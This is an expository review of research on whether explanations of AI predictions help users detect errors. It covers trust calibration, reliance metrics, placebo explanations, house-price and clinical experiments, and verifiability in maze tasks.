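When González and colleagues examined the answers that had misled people, they attributed 60 to 65% of the mistakes to evidence that was plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents. Its evidence was that he was a Portuguese priest and friar, which is true and plausible for a patron saint but has nothing to do with adoption.

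Another 30 to 35% involved words shared by the question and the evidence. When asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30. The evidence it gave was that 30 teams play in the National League and American League, with 15 in each. Many users accepted the answer of 30, even though the evidence contained the correct number.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful or useful, and plausibility can even be a bad goal for error detection. Researchers often measure it by comparing the words a tool highlights with the words people would choose. If a model relied on "Posting", a faithful explanation would do badly on this test, while one that highlighted "God" would do well and hide the fault. In one comparison of types of highlighting, Sun reports that linked phrases did best on most measures, but that there was a trade-off between matching people's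 choices and one test of faithfulness.

To measure utility, researchers can compare people's accuracy with and without the explanation, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) does. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and people accept 70% of the right ones and reject 60% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is 65%. If a plausible explanation makes them 10 points more likely to accept any answer, they accept 80% of the right ones but reject only 50% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is still 65%. Users might like the explanation even though it hasn't helped them decide, and their own ratings may not reveal this. In each of González and colleagues' groups given confidence or evidence, at least 80% of participants said the responses helped them, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 78%.

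Wan and colleagues found that plausible reasons influenced counsellors at a European public employment agency, who used a model with 95 features to assess people's risk of long-term unemployment. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features with the largest Shapley values, while those at three others did not. Counsellors with explanations became relatively more confident when the listed features matched those they already treated as important. But a match shows only that the model uses features the counsellor considers important, and both could be wrong. Counsellors could also mistake an explanation of the model's score for an explanation of why someone is unemployed. For example, "Aged 56 or over" may have raised the score without being the reason that a particular person can't find work.

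A faithful explanation can also be useless if people can't understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, and asked them to predict a simulated AI's decisions. The task used artificial data, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Some of the differences in correctness had no detectable effect on how well people predicted the AI's decisions.

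## Should an explanation make users trust the system more?

People who can't judge whether an explanation is correct may still find it reassuring. Reassurance helps a user who has been rejecting good decisions, but it may also lead a user to accept a wrong one. Whether an explanation should raise trust therefore depends on how reliable the system is and how much the user already trusted it.

### Two aims

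Some designers want explanations to raise trust so that people will use the system. Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) warn in *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* that few people will adopt adaptive assistants whose actions and results they don't trust. Systems that learn as people use them also need trust to improve. A new mail filter makes many mistakes and gets better only if its owner keeps correcting it. Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2007) point out in *User Interaction with User-Adaptive Information Filters* that people need enough trust to make that effort before the results are good.

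*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of an optimisation program in the form of rules, pictures and prose, and all three raised users' scores on a trust questionnaire. That is a success if explanations should make users trust a system more, but the scores alone don't show whether that trust was warranted.

The other aim is to fit trust to the system's reliability. In their 2004 review of trust in automation, Lee and See call this *calibrated trust*, meaning that users' confidence matches what the system can and cannot do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) states that too much trust exposes people to preventable harm, while too little deprives them of a good system's benefits. On this view, an explanation of a bad system should lower trust. LIME's explanations lowered students' trust by showing them that the wolf classifier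 was relying on snow.

Even perfectly calibrated trust doesn't guarantee that a user will catch any errors. Suppose a user knows that a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 but can't tell which 80. If the user would be right less often working alone, the best policy is to accept every decision, which catches no errors. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about errors that follow no recognisable pattern. To do better, the user needs information that separates the wrong decisions from the right ones.

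### What CALO's users wanted

Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton studied people who were testing CALO, the office assistant that learned some of its procedures, and identified eight themes that affected their trust in it. They concluded that an assistant able to explain itself could address most of the users' concerns. In earlier interviews, many of CALO's users had said they would trust results with named sources.

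Interviews like these are a good way to discover what puzzles people, including problems the researchers hadn't thought of, but they are much weaker evidence of how explanations would affect them. A user who says "I would trust it if it showed its sources" is predicting their reaction to a feature they may never have used.

People may also ignore explanations. Cramer and colleagues tested an art recommender for the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam on 15 people. Seven used a version that displayed the topics it had inferred they liked, with a "why?" button for each recommended topic. None clicked it. They trusted the recommender no more than the other eight did, and were less convinced that it was improving with their feedback. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest increase in trust. Some of the topics, such as "inscriptions", may have meant little to the participants.

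### What do studies count as trust?

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish three things that researchers measure as trust. *Perceived trust* is what users report, usually in a questionnaire. *Demonstrated trust* is what they do, such as accepting a recommendation, and is very close to reliance. *Actual trust* combines the two and is meant to capture why people trust the system. Two papers can therefore both report that explanations raised trust when one measured questionnaire answers and the other counted accepted recommendations.

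The timing of the measurement matters as well. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf, 2016), 15 people used a program that learned to label passages of an interview transcript, and reported at regular intervals how much they trusted it. Trust rose and then returned to its original level among people who saw explanations, but declined among those who didn't. One person with explanations became less trusting when the labels "started to go a little bit wrong". Holliday and colleagues note that a single questionnaire at the end would have suggested that explanations had no effect. But they describe only two people from each group in detail, and the overall difference in trust was not statistically significant.

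Calibrated trust falls when a system gets worse, but users can only react to the errors they notice. Cramer and colleagues observed 48 people using spam filters at work and found that they based their trust mainly on the mistakes they had seen. Those mistakes are a poor guide to a filter's reliability, because its worst mistakes stay in the junk folder, where users may never see them.

### When accuracy rises and error detection falls

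A more direct approach is to count how often people accept the system's right and wrong decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions, 80 of them right. A user accepts or rejects each one without seeing explanations, then does the same with explanations on a similar set of cases.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong decisions accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 18 |
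| Errors caught, out of 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Correct final judgements, out of 100 | 68 | 78 |

A final judgement is correct if the user accepts a right decision or rejects a wrong one, so the user makes 60 + 8 = 68 correct judgements without explanations and 76 + 2 = 78 with them. The user also accepts 94 decisions with explanations instead of 72, and might well report more trust. Accuracy improves, but the user catches only 2 errors instead of 8.

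The user's accuracy rises because right decisions are four times as common as wrong ones. The user gains 16 correct judgements by accepting more right decisions and loses 6 by accepting more wrong ones. A user who accepted every decision without reading the explanations would do slightly better still, with 80 correct judgements.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the mistakes cost. Let rejecting a right decision cost 1 unit and accepting a wrong one cost k units. The total cost is then

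20 + 12k without explanations, and 4 + 18k with them.

The explanations make the user worse off if k is greater than 16/6, or about 2.7. When a mail filter hides messages, rejecting a right decision means moving an advert back to the inbox, which wastes a few seconds. Accepting a wrong one can mean an unpaid bill. Most people would put k far above 2.7, so these explanations would leave them worse off, despite the higher accuracy.

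### Did the advice change the user's mind?

Acceptance rates also don't distinguish users who accepted a wrong decision because the system misled them from those who made the same mistake independently. Schemmer and colleagues separate the two by asking people to decide alone, showing them the AI's advice, and letting them decide again. They then calculate two rates, using only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice and exactly one of them was right.

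*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they should:

RAIR = (cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person switched) / (all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right)

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) measures how often they keep their own answer when they should:

RSR = (cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person didn't switch) / (all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong)

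To apply these to the 100 decisions, suppose each has two possible answers. Working alone, the user correctly answers 50 of the 80 cases the system gets right and 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. Suppose also that the user never changes an answer that matches the system's.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 10/30 = 33% | 26/30 = 87% |
| RSR | 8/10 = 80% | 2/10 = 20% |

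Without explanations, the user accepted 12 wrong decisions, but in 10 of these cases the user had made the same mistake independently. The system's advice changed a right answer to a wrong one in only 2 cases, compared with 8 when explanations were given.

RSR leaves out the 10 shared mistakes. This makes sense for measuring the influence of advice, but these mistakes matter for error detection because a good explanation might show the user that both they and the system are wrong, for example by revealing that the system relied on the same out-of-date salary as the user.

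Schemmer and colleagues used the two rates in an experiment with 200 people, one of whom they later excluded. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake, in two steps as described above. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, while the others also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by LIME. The AI's normal accuracy was 86%, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on exactly half of them.

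| | Answer only | Answer with highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting led people to accept correct advice more often when they had been wrong, although this effect was of borderline statistical significance. It did not significantly change how often they resisted wrong advice. Trust was almost the same in both groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

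The RSR of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, needs to be compared with the RAIR. Without highlighting, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (the RAIR) and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (100% minus the RSR), so they mostly kept their first answers whether or not the advice was right. With highlighting, the figures were 38.9% and 30.6%, so people were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, mainly because they recognised more of the good advice.

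The difficulty of the task may explain why highlighting didn't help participants catch errors. People who judged the reviews without the AI did little better than guessing, so participants probably knew little that they could use to challenge the AI's reasons.

### Explanations with nothing in them

If explanations can change behaviour, their content may not be the cause. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let somebody else go first. For a small job, 60% agreed to a plain request and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the person should go first, 93% agreed.

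In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a diet app. A *placebic explanation* looks like an explanation but conveys no information. Three groups of ten people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read that the app used the mother's details to calculate her calorie needs, and saw the app's level of certainty about each recommendation.

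| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad it recommended for lunch | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The people with placebic explanations had learned nothing about the algorithm, yet most felt that they understood it. Four followed its recommendation against the mother's wishes. (This wasn't clearly a mistake, because she was prepared to eat salad if avoiding it would affect the result too much.)

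The study was small, all the participants had a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues present the results as a reason for larger studies. The placebo is also a problem because it combined a poor reason with a claim about the meal. It told users that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Some people may have chosen the salad because they believed it would give them the best result, and would have chosen it even if no reason had been given.

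Later evidence is mixed, and shows that people don't always ignore what an explanation says. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Some received an AI's prediction with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which the researchers call *bogus*. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation. Unlike placebic explanations, bogus ones have content that people can disagree with. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested 1,192 people and found that the effect of a deceptive explanation depended on whether its logic was valid.

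*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations for forecasts of a household's electricity use, along with a placebo, on two language models standing in for people. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and the placebo raised confidence about as much as the real text did. This is at best indirect evidence about human trust, but the paper also cites research in which people found placebo explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

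A placebo group, which receives empty explanations, is useful even if the effect is small. If real explanations raise trust by 10 points compared with no explanation, and empty ones raise it by 8, only 2 points can be attributed to the content of the real explanations.

### Can explanations calibrate trust?

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that explanations can calibrate trust as one of five false assumptions behind research on explainable AI. For an explanation to calibrate trust, users would have to judge its content case by case, but Afroogh and colleagues argue that users treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence. Explanations then increase trust in wrong decisions as well as right ones, and people rely on the system too much.

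Their criticism covers post-hoc explanations, not models that people can read. They also agree that a system can calibrate users' trust by making them take an active part, for example by having them say why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it.

Afroogh and colleagues rely mainly on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They summarize it as finding that, when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. This is a good reason not to judge explanations by trust ratings. It is weaker evidence that users ignore the content of explanations, because somebody who reads a convincing explanation carefully may accept the same wrong answer as somebody who only notices that an explanation is there.

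A second source, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covers complacency and bias in people's use of automation. It predates LIME by six years, so it can support the claim that people defer to machines but not show how they respond to modern explanations. A third concerns a language model's written reasons for its recommendations in neuroradiology. Afroogh and colleagues say that fluent reasons encouraged deference even when the recommendations were wrong. They call the model GPT-4, although the title of the paper they cite refers to GPT-3.5. Elsewhere they write that "studies show" similar trust in genuine and placebic explanations, but they cite only one study, the 30-person one with the diet app.

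They also list cases in which detailed explanations made users aware of a system's limits and so reduced their trust. They acknowledge that this loss of trust could count as a failure or a success. It is a success if the aim is calibrated trust and the limits are real.

The best reply to their argument is that results differ between kinds of explanation. Schemmer and colleagues tabulate ten comparisons from five earlier studies of explanations and appropriate reliance. Explanations helped in three, did harm in three and had no effect in four. Explanations that weighted or highlighted the features behind a single decision helped in two studies, did harm in two and made no difference in one, so the form of an explanation doesn't by itself determine whether it helps. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, one of the two where these explanations did harm, explanations that adapted to the AI's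 confidence helped.

Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results in 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. Attempts to improve it, through explanations and other methods, had a positive effect in 7 studies, a negative effect in 5 and no explicit effect in 6. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about doctors or loan officers who know their subject well.

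Explanations can therefore sometimes calibrate trust, but simply adding one is an unreliable way to do it. A list of reasons shows users what influenced a decision, but often not how likely it is to be wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations that showed where and why an AI might fail improved reliance more than generic accounts of its reasoning. For the mail filter, such an explanation might be "This filter often hides genuine first bills from tradespeople." A user who read it would know to check the junk folder after hiring a roofer, and could still trust the filter with adverts for watches.

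## Do people shown explanations catch more errors by prediction models?

Most explanations describe how a system reached a decision and leave users to work out whether it was wrong. In experiments with prediction models, which estimate things like prices or diagnoses, some explanations helped people catch errors, but many made no clear difference. In one series of experiments, people corrected a large error less when they could see how the model worked.

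### One bedroom, three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model trained on sales from New York's Upper West Side.

Everybody saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one and, with one exception, the same estimates from the model. Only the description of the model varied. Some people learned that it used two of the facts (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others that it used all eight. Within each group, some also saw the model's *coefficients*, the amounts it added for each bathroom, each square foot and so on, while the rest saw the model as a black box.

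In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what the model would estimate, saw its actual estimate and then gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model.

The last two apartments were odd. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. One of the two apartments, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, so the model priced it $700,000 above an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay that much for two more bathrooms in such a small space, so people should have estimated a price well below the model's.

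People who saw the coefficients had the $350,000 figure on their screens, yet they stayed closer to the model's estimate than people who couldn't see that figure. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The result was the same. The 2021 version of the paper gives the average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment. Each cell has two groups because some people had the two-feature model and others the eight-feature one.

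| | Saw the coefficients | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | $1.48 million and $1.38 million | $1.36 million and $1.25 million |
| Prices a tenth as high | $146,000 and $136,000 | $132,000 and $122,000 |

This apartment had no real selling price, so the researchers had to judge that the model's estimate was too high. The other odd apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, and the model overpriced it too. Seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's estimate for the real apartment, but it left their estimates further from the selling price. People who weren't shown a model did better on this apartment than those who were.

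Seeing the two-feature model's coefficients did help people understand it. In the first experiment, their guesses of its estimates for ordinary apartments were off by an average of $132,000, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups. So people can get better at predicting a model's output without noticing more of its errors.

### Did the coefficients distract people?

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before learning there would be a model. They then saw the model and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people shown the black box, and better than people who had seen coefficients in the first two experiments.

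Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of coefficients caused information overload and kept people from noticing the odd combination of rooms. People who first priced the apartment themselves got a chance to notice it while doing so.

But another possible cause is that people kept their final estimates close to their own guesses of the model's prediction. In the first two experiments, they could see those guesses while giving their final estimates. People who knew the coefficients could work out that the prediction would be high. People with the black box wrongly assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower.

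The fourth experiment therefore dropped the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half of the 800 participants saw the odd apartments with a warning above them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The researchers also added an even smaller apartment with three bathrooms.

| Average estimate | Saw the coefficients | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
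| 726 square feet, warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw the coefficients, so the guessing step can't have been the whole cause. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and fell by about half for the smaller one, where it was no longer statistically significant.

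This is consistent with information overload, though the researchers didn't record what people looked at. The warning also pointed to the problem, which an ordinary explanation doesn't do, and it may have hinted that a lower price was the right answer. A company could train a second program to flag unusual cases, but a model can also be wrong about cases that look ordinary.

The participants were members of the public who used a simple model for a short time. People who know the subject well, or who work with the same model for months, might make better use of its coefficients.

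### Clinicians and a biased model

In a 2023 trial in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested people who knew more about their subject, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. The trade publication *The Hospitalist* reports that each participant saw nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each case, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

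An AI model gave predictions for six of the cases. In three of the six, the predictions were systematically biased, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.

About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. The researchers meant the biased models' heatmaps to be obviously wrong. The age-biased model's heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their judgements. The table shows how their accuracy changed with AI.

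| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 points. Showing heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points, and this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that patients did not have.

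A heatmap over the bones shows only indirectly that the model is using the patient's age. The clinician has to see that the colour is in the wrong place, realise that the model must be relying on something other than the lungs, and then discount its prediction. In University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand an explanation before it can help them. A sentence such as "This prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, but the trial didn't test one.

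Clinicians in this online survey each saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to learn how the model behaved. In a hospital, they might notice after a few weeks that it predicted pneumonia for nearly every elderly patient. They would also be busier and would sometimes have to act before anyone knew the right diagnosis.

### Easy and hard decisions

How useful an explanation is may also depend on how sure people are of the answer without it. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All of them saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw LIME highlights of the words that had counted most for and against it.

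The researchers chose 14 biographies that the AI had got wrong. To measure how hard each one was, they used the answers of participants who had classified it without the AI. If a is the share of people who gave the most common answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

A biography's difficulty score measures how much people disagree about which of five professions it describes. The score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.5 if 60% agree, and 1 if each profession is chosen about 20% of the time, as would happen with random guessing. A biography therefore counts as easy even if nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer.

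People accepted more of the AI's wrong answers as the biographies got harder. On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted fewer wrong answers than people who didn't. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies, people who saw the highlighting accepted slightly more.

The evidence for this pattern is moderate. The pattern was statistically significant for how often people agreed with the AI's wrong answers, but not for how often they chose the right profession. There were only 14 biographies, and many had difficulties between 0.4 and 0.5, so a few unusual biographies could have affected the result. Even on the easy biographies, people who saw the AI's wrong answer made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

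Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who already know the answer can check the AI's reasons against it. The words that led the AI to choose "professor" look irrelevant in a biography that is plainly about a surgeon, but they look like evidence in one that could be about either. Highlighting such words might therefore help someone who supervises large numbers of easy decisions, such as removing obvious abuse from a website, but not a doctor with a patient who is hard to diagnose.

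### Can the user check the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) propose a general account of these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the answer is correct.

Their main example is an AI that has to decide whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it just answers "yes", the user has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws a path, the user can check whether the path crosses a wall. Computer scientists study many problems like this, where a solution is hard to find but quick to check.

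Checking can make even a bad AI useful. Suppose an AI is right with probability q, a person working alone is right with probability h, and the person can always tell whether the AI's answer is correct. The person accepts the AI's right answers and solves the other problems alone. If the person does equally well on both kinds of problem, then

combined accuracy = q + (1 − q) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right 10% of the time. A person who is right 80% of the time when working alone would improve to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), and a person who is right 50% of the time would improve to 55%.

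Most explanations don't let the user check whether a prediction is correct. If a model predicts that a prisoner will be arrested again after release, a list of the features it used doesn't show whether that will happen. Fok and Weld say such a list often fails to expose mistakes because a model can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible or right for a reason that sounds foolish. In the second case, the user may reject a good answer.

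Even when the explanation is a path through a maze, users can fully check the model's answer only if the path is valid. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that there is a way out. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route may still lead to the exit.

Whether an explanation helps users catch errors also depends on the question the AI is answering. Suppose an AI has to identify the nearest of three exits and draws a path to one of them. The user can check that the path is valid but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this problem. The user could then compare the exits easily, but would still have to trust that no shorter path existed.

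For a single decision, they consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. If the path through the maze is valid, it doesn't matter whether the AI found it by searching or by guessing.

They support their account with a table of 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies, which shows whether each test achieved *complementary performance*, where people with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. Five tests did, and in all five the explanation helped people check the answer. These five include a maze study and the experiment by González and colleagues in which people accepted or rejected answers from Wikipedia. In three more tests, people with the AI also did better than either alone, but they did about as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. Most of the other tests used feature weights or highlighted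 words.

### The cost of checking

People may not check an answer even when an explanation makes it possible. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. It suggests that many earlier experiments found no effect because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if an AI explains its calorie estimate for a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, a person has to judge every ingredient to check it, which is hardly easier than estimating the whole meal.

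As an invented example of how this could work, suppose an AI is wrong a fifth of the time and a user loses 30 units by accepting a wrong answer. A user who accepts every answer then loses 0.2 × 30 = 6 units on average. Let s be the effort of solving a maze and c the effort of checking the AI's path, in the same units. A user who checks also has to solve the maze whenever the AI is wrong, so checking takes an average effort of c + 0.2s.

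| | Accept the answer | Solve the maze alone | Check the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze (s = 2, c = 1) | 6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Hard maze, clear path (s = 10, c = 1) | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Hard maze, confusing path (s = 10, c = 9) | 6 | 10 | 11 |

On the easy maze, a sensible user catches the errors with or without a path, because solving the maze takes little effort compared with the risk of accepting a wrong answer. On the hard maze, the effort of solving it outweighs that risk, so the user accepts the AI's answer unless the AI draws a path that is easy to follow. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance most when a task is hard and checking is easy.

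In five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. Participants had to pick the real exit of a maze from four possible ones. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path to the suggested exit went through a wall.

In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path highlighted. The path made no clear difference on the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted. On the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers had also expected a benefit on the medium mazes but didn't find one.

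Other studies in the series varied how hard the explanation was to check. A highlighted path was easy to follow, but people given directions such as "left, up, right, up" had to trace the path themselves. One version coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake stand out. Overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to check. It also fell when people earned more money for right answers, so people don't always accept an AI's answers without thinking.

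These results need not conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that explanations helped with easy decisions and not hard ones, because "hard" means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes a lot of work but has one clear answer, and the highlighted path saves most of the work. A hard biography is short, but its facts fit more than one profession, and highlighting some of the words doesn't settle which is right.

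### What would count against this account?

The idea that explanations help when people can verify the answer is plausible but easy to apply after the fact. One can always say that an explanation helped because it allowed verification, or failed because checking was impossible or too much work. For instance, highlighted words don't prove what somebody's profession is, yet Zhang and colleagues regard their results as support for Fok and Weld because people could verify the easy cases themselves.

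A fair test would measure verifiability first. Researchers could time one group checking answers with and without each type of explanation, and record how often they checked correctly. They could then predict which explanations would help a second group. The account would be weakened if explanations that sped up accurate checking didn't help people reject wrong answers, or if explanations that didn't help with checking helped people reject wrong answers just as well. The missing benefit on medium mazes is a minor problem of the first kind, unless people could still solve those mazes easily on their own.

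Some evidence suggests that explanations can help even when they don't verify the answer. In the earlier study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, seeing that the AI had been wrong about two similar cases gave people a very good reason to doubt its new answer, though it didn't prove the answer wrong. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can reveal a flaw serious enough to justify rejecting the answer, but they think this is rare. They also describe verification as a matter of degree. Read this way, their claim is close to the earlier point that an odd explanation is useful only if it is much more common for wrong answers than for right ones.

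Their table also sets a higher standard than catching errors, since a user with explanations must be more accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an AI is right in 95 cases out of 100. With explanations, a user corrects two of its five mistakes but wrongly overrules four right answers. The final accuracy is 95 + 2 − 4 = 93%, which would count as a failure in the table. But if the same user had corrected no mistakes without explanations, the explanations did help with error detection. A table of how many wrong and right answers people rejected would be better evidence of whether explanations help people catch errors.

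### Finding systematic faults

Fok and Weld limit their account to single decisions. They say explanations may be more useful for finding faults in a model as a whole. Someone who checks an AI's path through a maze learns whether that path is right, but not what kinds of maze the AI tends to get wrong.

In the apartment experiments, participants who saw the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its price for a three-bathroom apartment. But the researchers had used the same coefficients to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and had designed the apartment accordingly. They were looking for a fault and had time to think, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

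A simple model's coefficients show everything it uses, but people looking for faults in a large neural network have to rely on post-hoc explanations. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these explanations can reveal a *spurious correlation*, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. In their study, people who didn't know what cue to look for became more doubtful of faulty dog-breed classifiers when they saw explanations, but didn't reject the classifiers.

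The same researchers also tested the explanation tools directly, using models whose faults they had planted themselves. In one case, they trained a model to judge the age group of a child's hand from an X-ray, after adding a hospital's tag to all the training images of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that the model relied on the tag, they took images without it that the model had placed in other age groups, and added the tag to them. The *spurious score* is

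(images that switch to the pre-puberty group) / (all images tested)

They called a model faulty if this score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue they tested.

They then compared explanations of faulty and normal models on X-rays with and without the tag. When the tag was present, several tools could show that the faulty model relied on it. They included untagged X-rays because somebody who doesn't know about the tag may look only at those. None of the tools could conclusively reveal the fault on these images. This is a serious limit on tools that highlight parts of an image, because they can't highlight a tag that isn't there.

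Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these tools can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. The person has to choose images that contain the cue and ask for an explanation of the category that goes with it. An engineer who already suspects the hospital tag can do this, but the tools may not lead anyone else to suspect it.

The clinical trial shows that people can miss a visible fault. The age-biased model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong parts of the X-ray, but clinicians were trying to diagnose the patient. Someone assigned to inspect 50 of the model's heatmaps might well have noticed that they kept highlighting bones.

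Checking individual answers can also help with this search, because each answer a user verifies adds to the cases where someone can count the mistakes.

### Have more recent studies changed the picture?

The most recent evidence is also mixed. Neither Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review nor Röber and colleagues' 2026 house-price experiment, both described earlier, shows that explanations reliably help people reject bad advice.

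Medical studies often measure something other than error detection. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the AI raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant. These figures are averages over all the scans, so they don't show how often the surgeons rejected the AI's wrong predictions.

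In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made clinicians more willing to accept the advice, even an uninformative explanation, would therefore have improved their accuracy. A study of error detection has to include enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

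If people miss errors because they don't examine the case, designers can use *cognitive forcing*, which means presenting a system's advice in a way that makes people think before they accept it. For example, a program can make users wait before they see an explanation, or give their own answer before they see the AI's.

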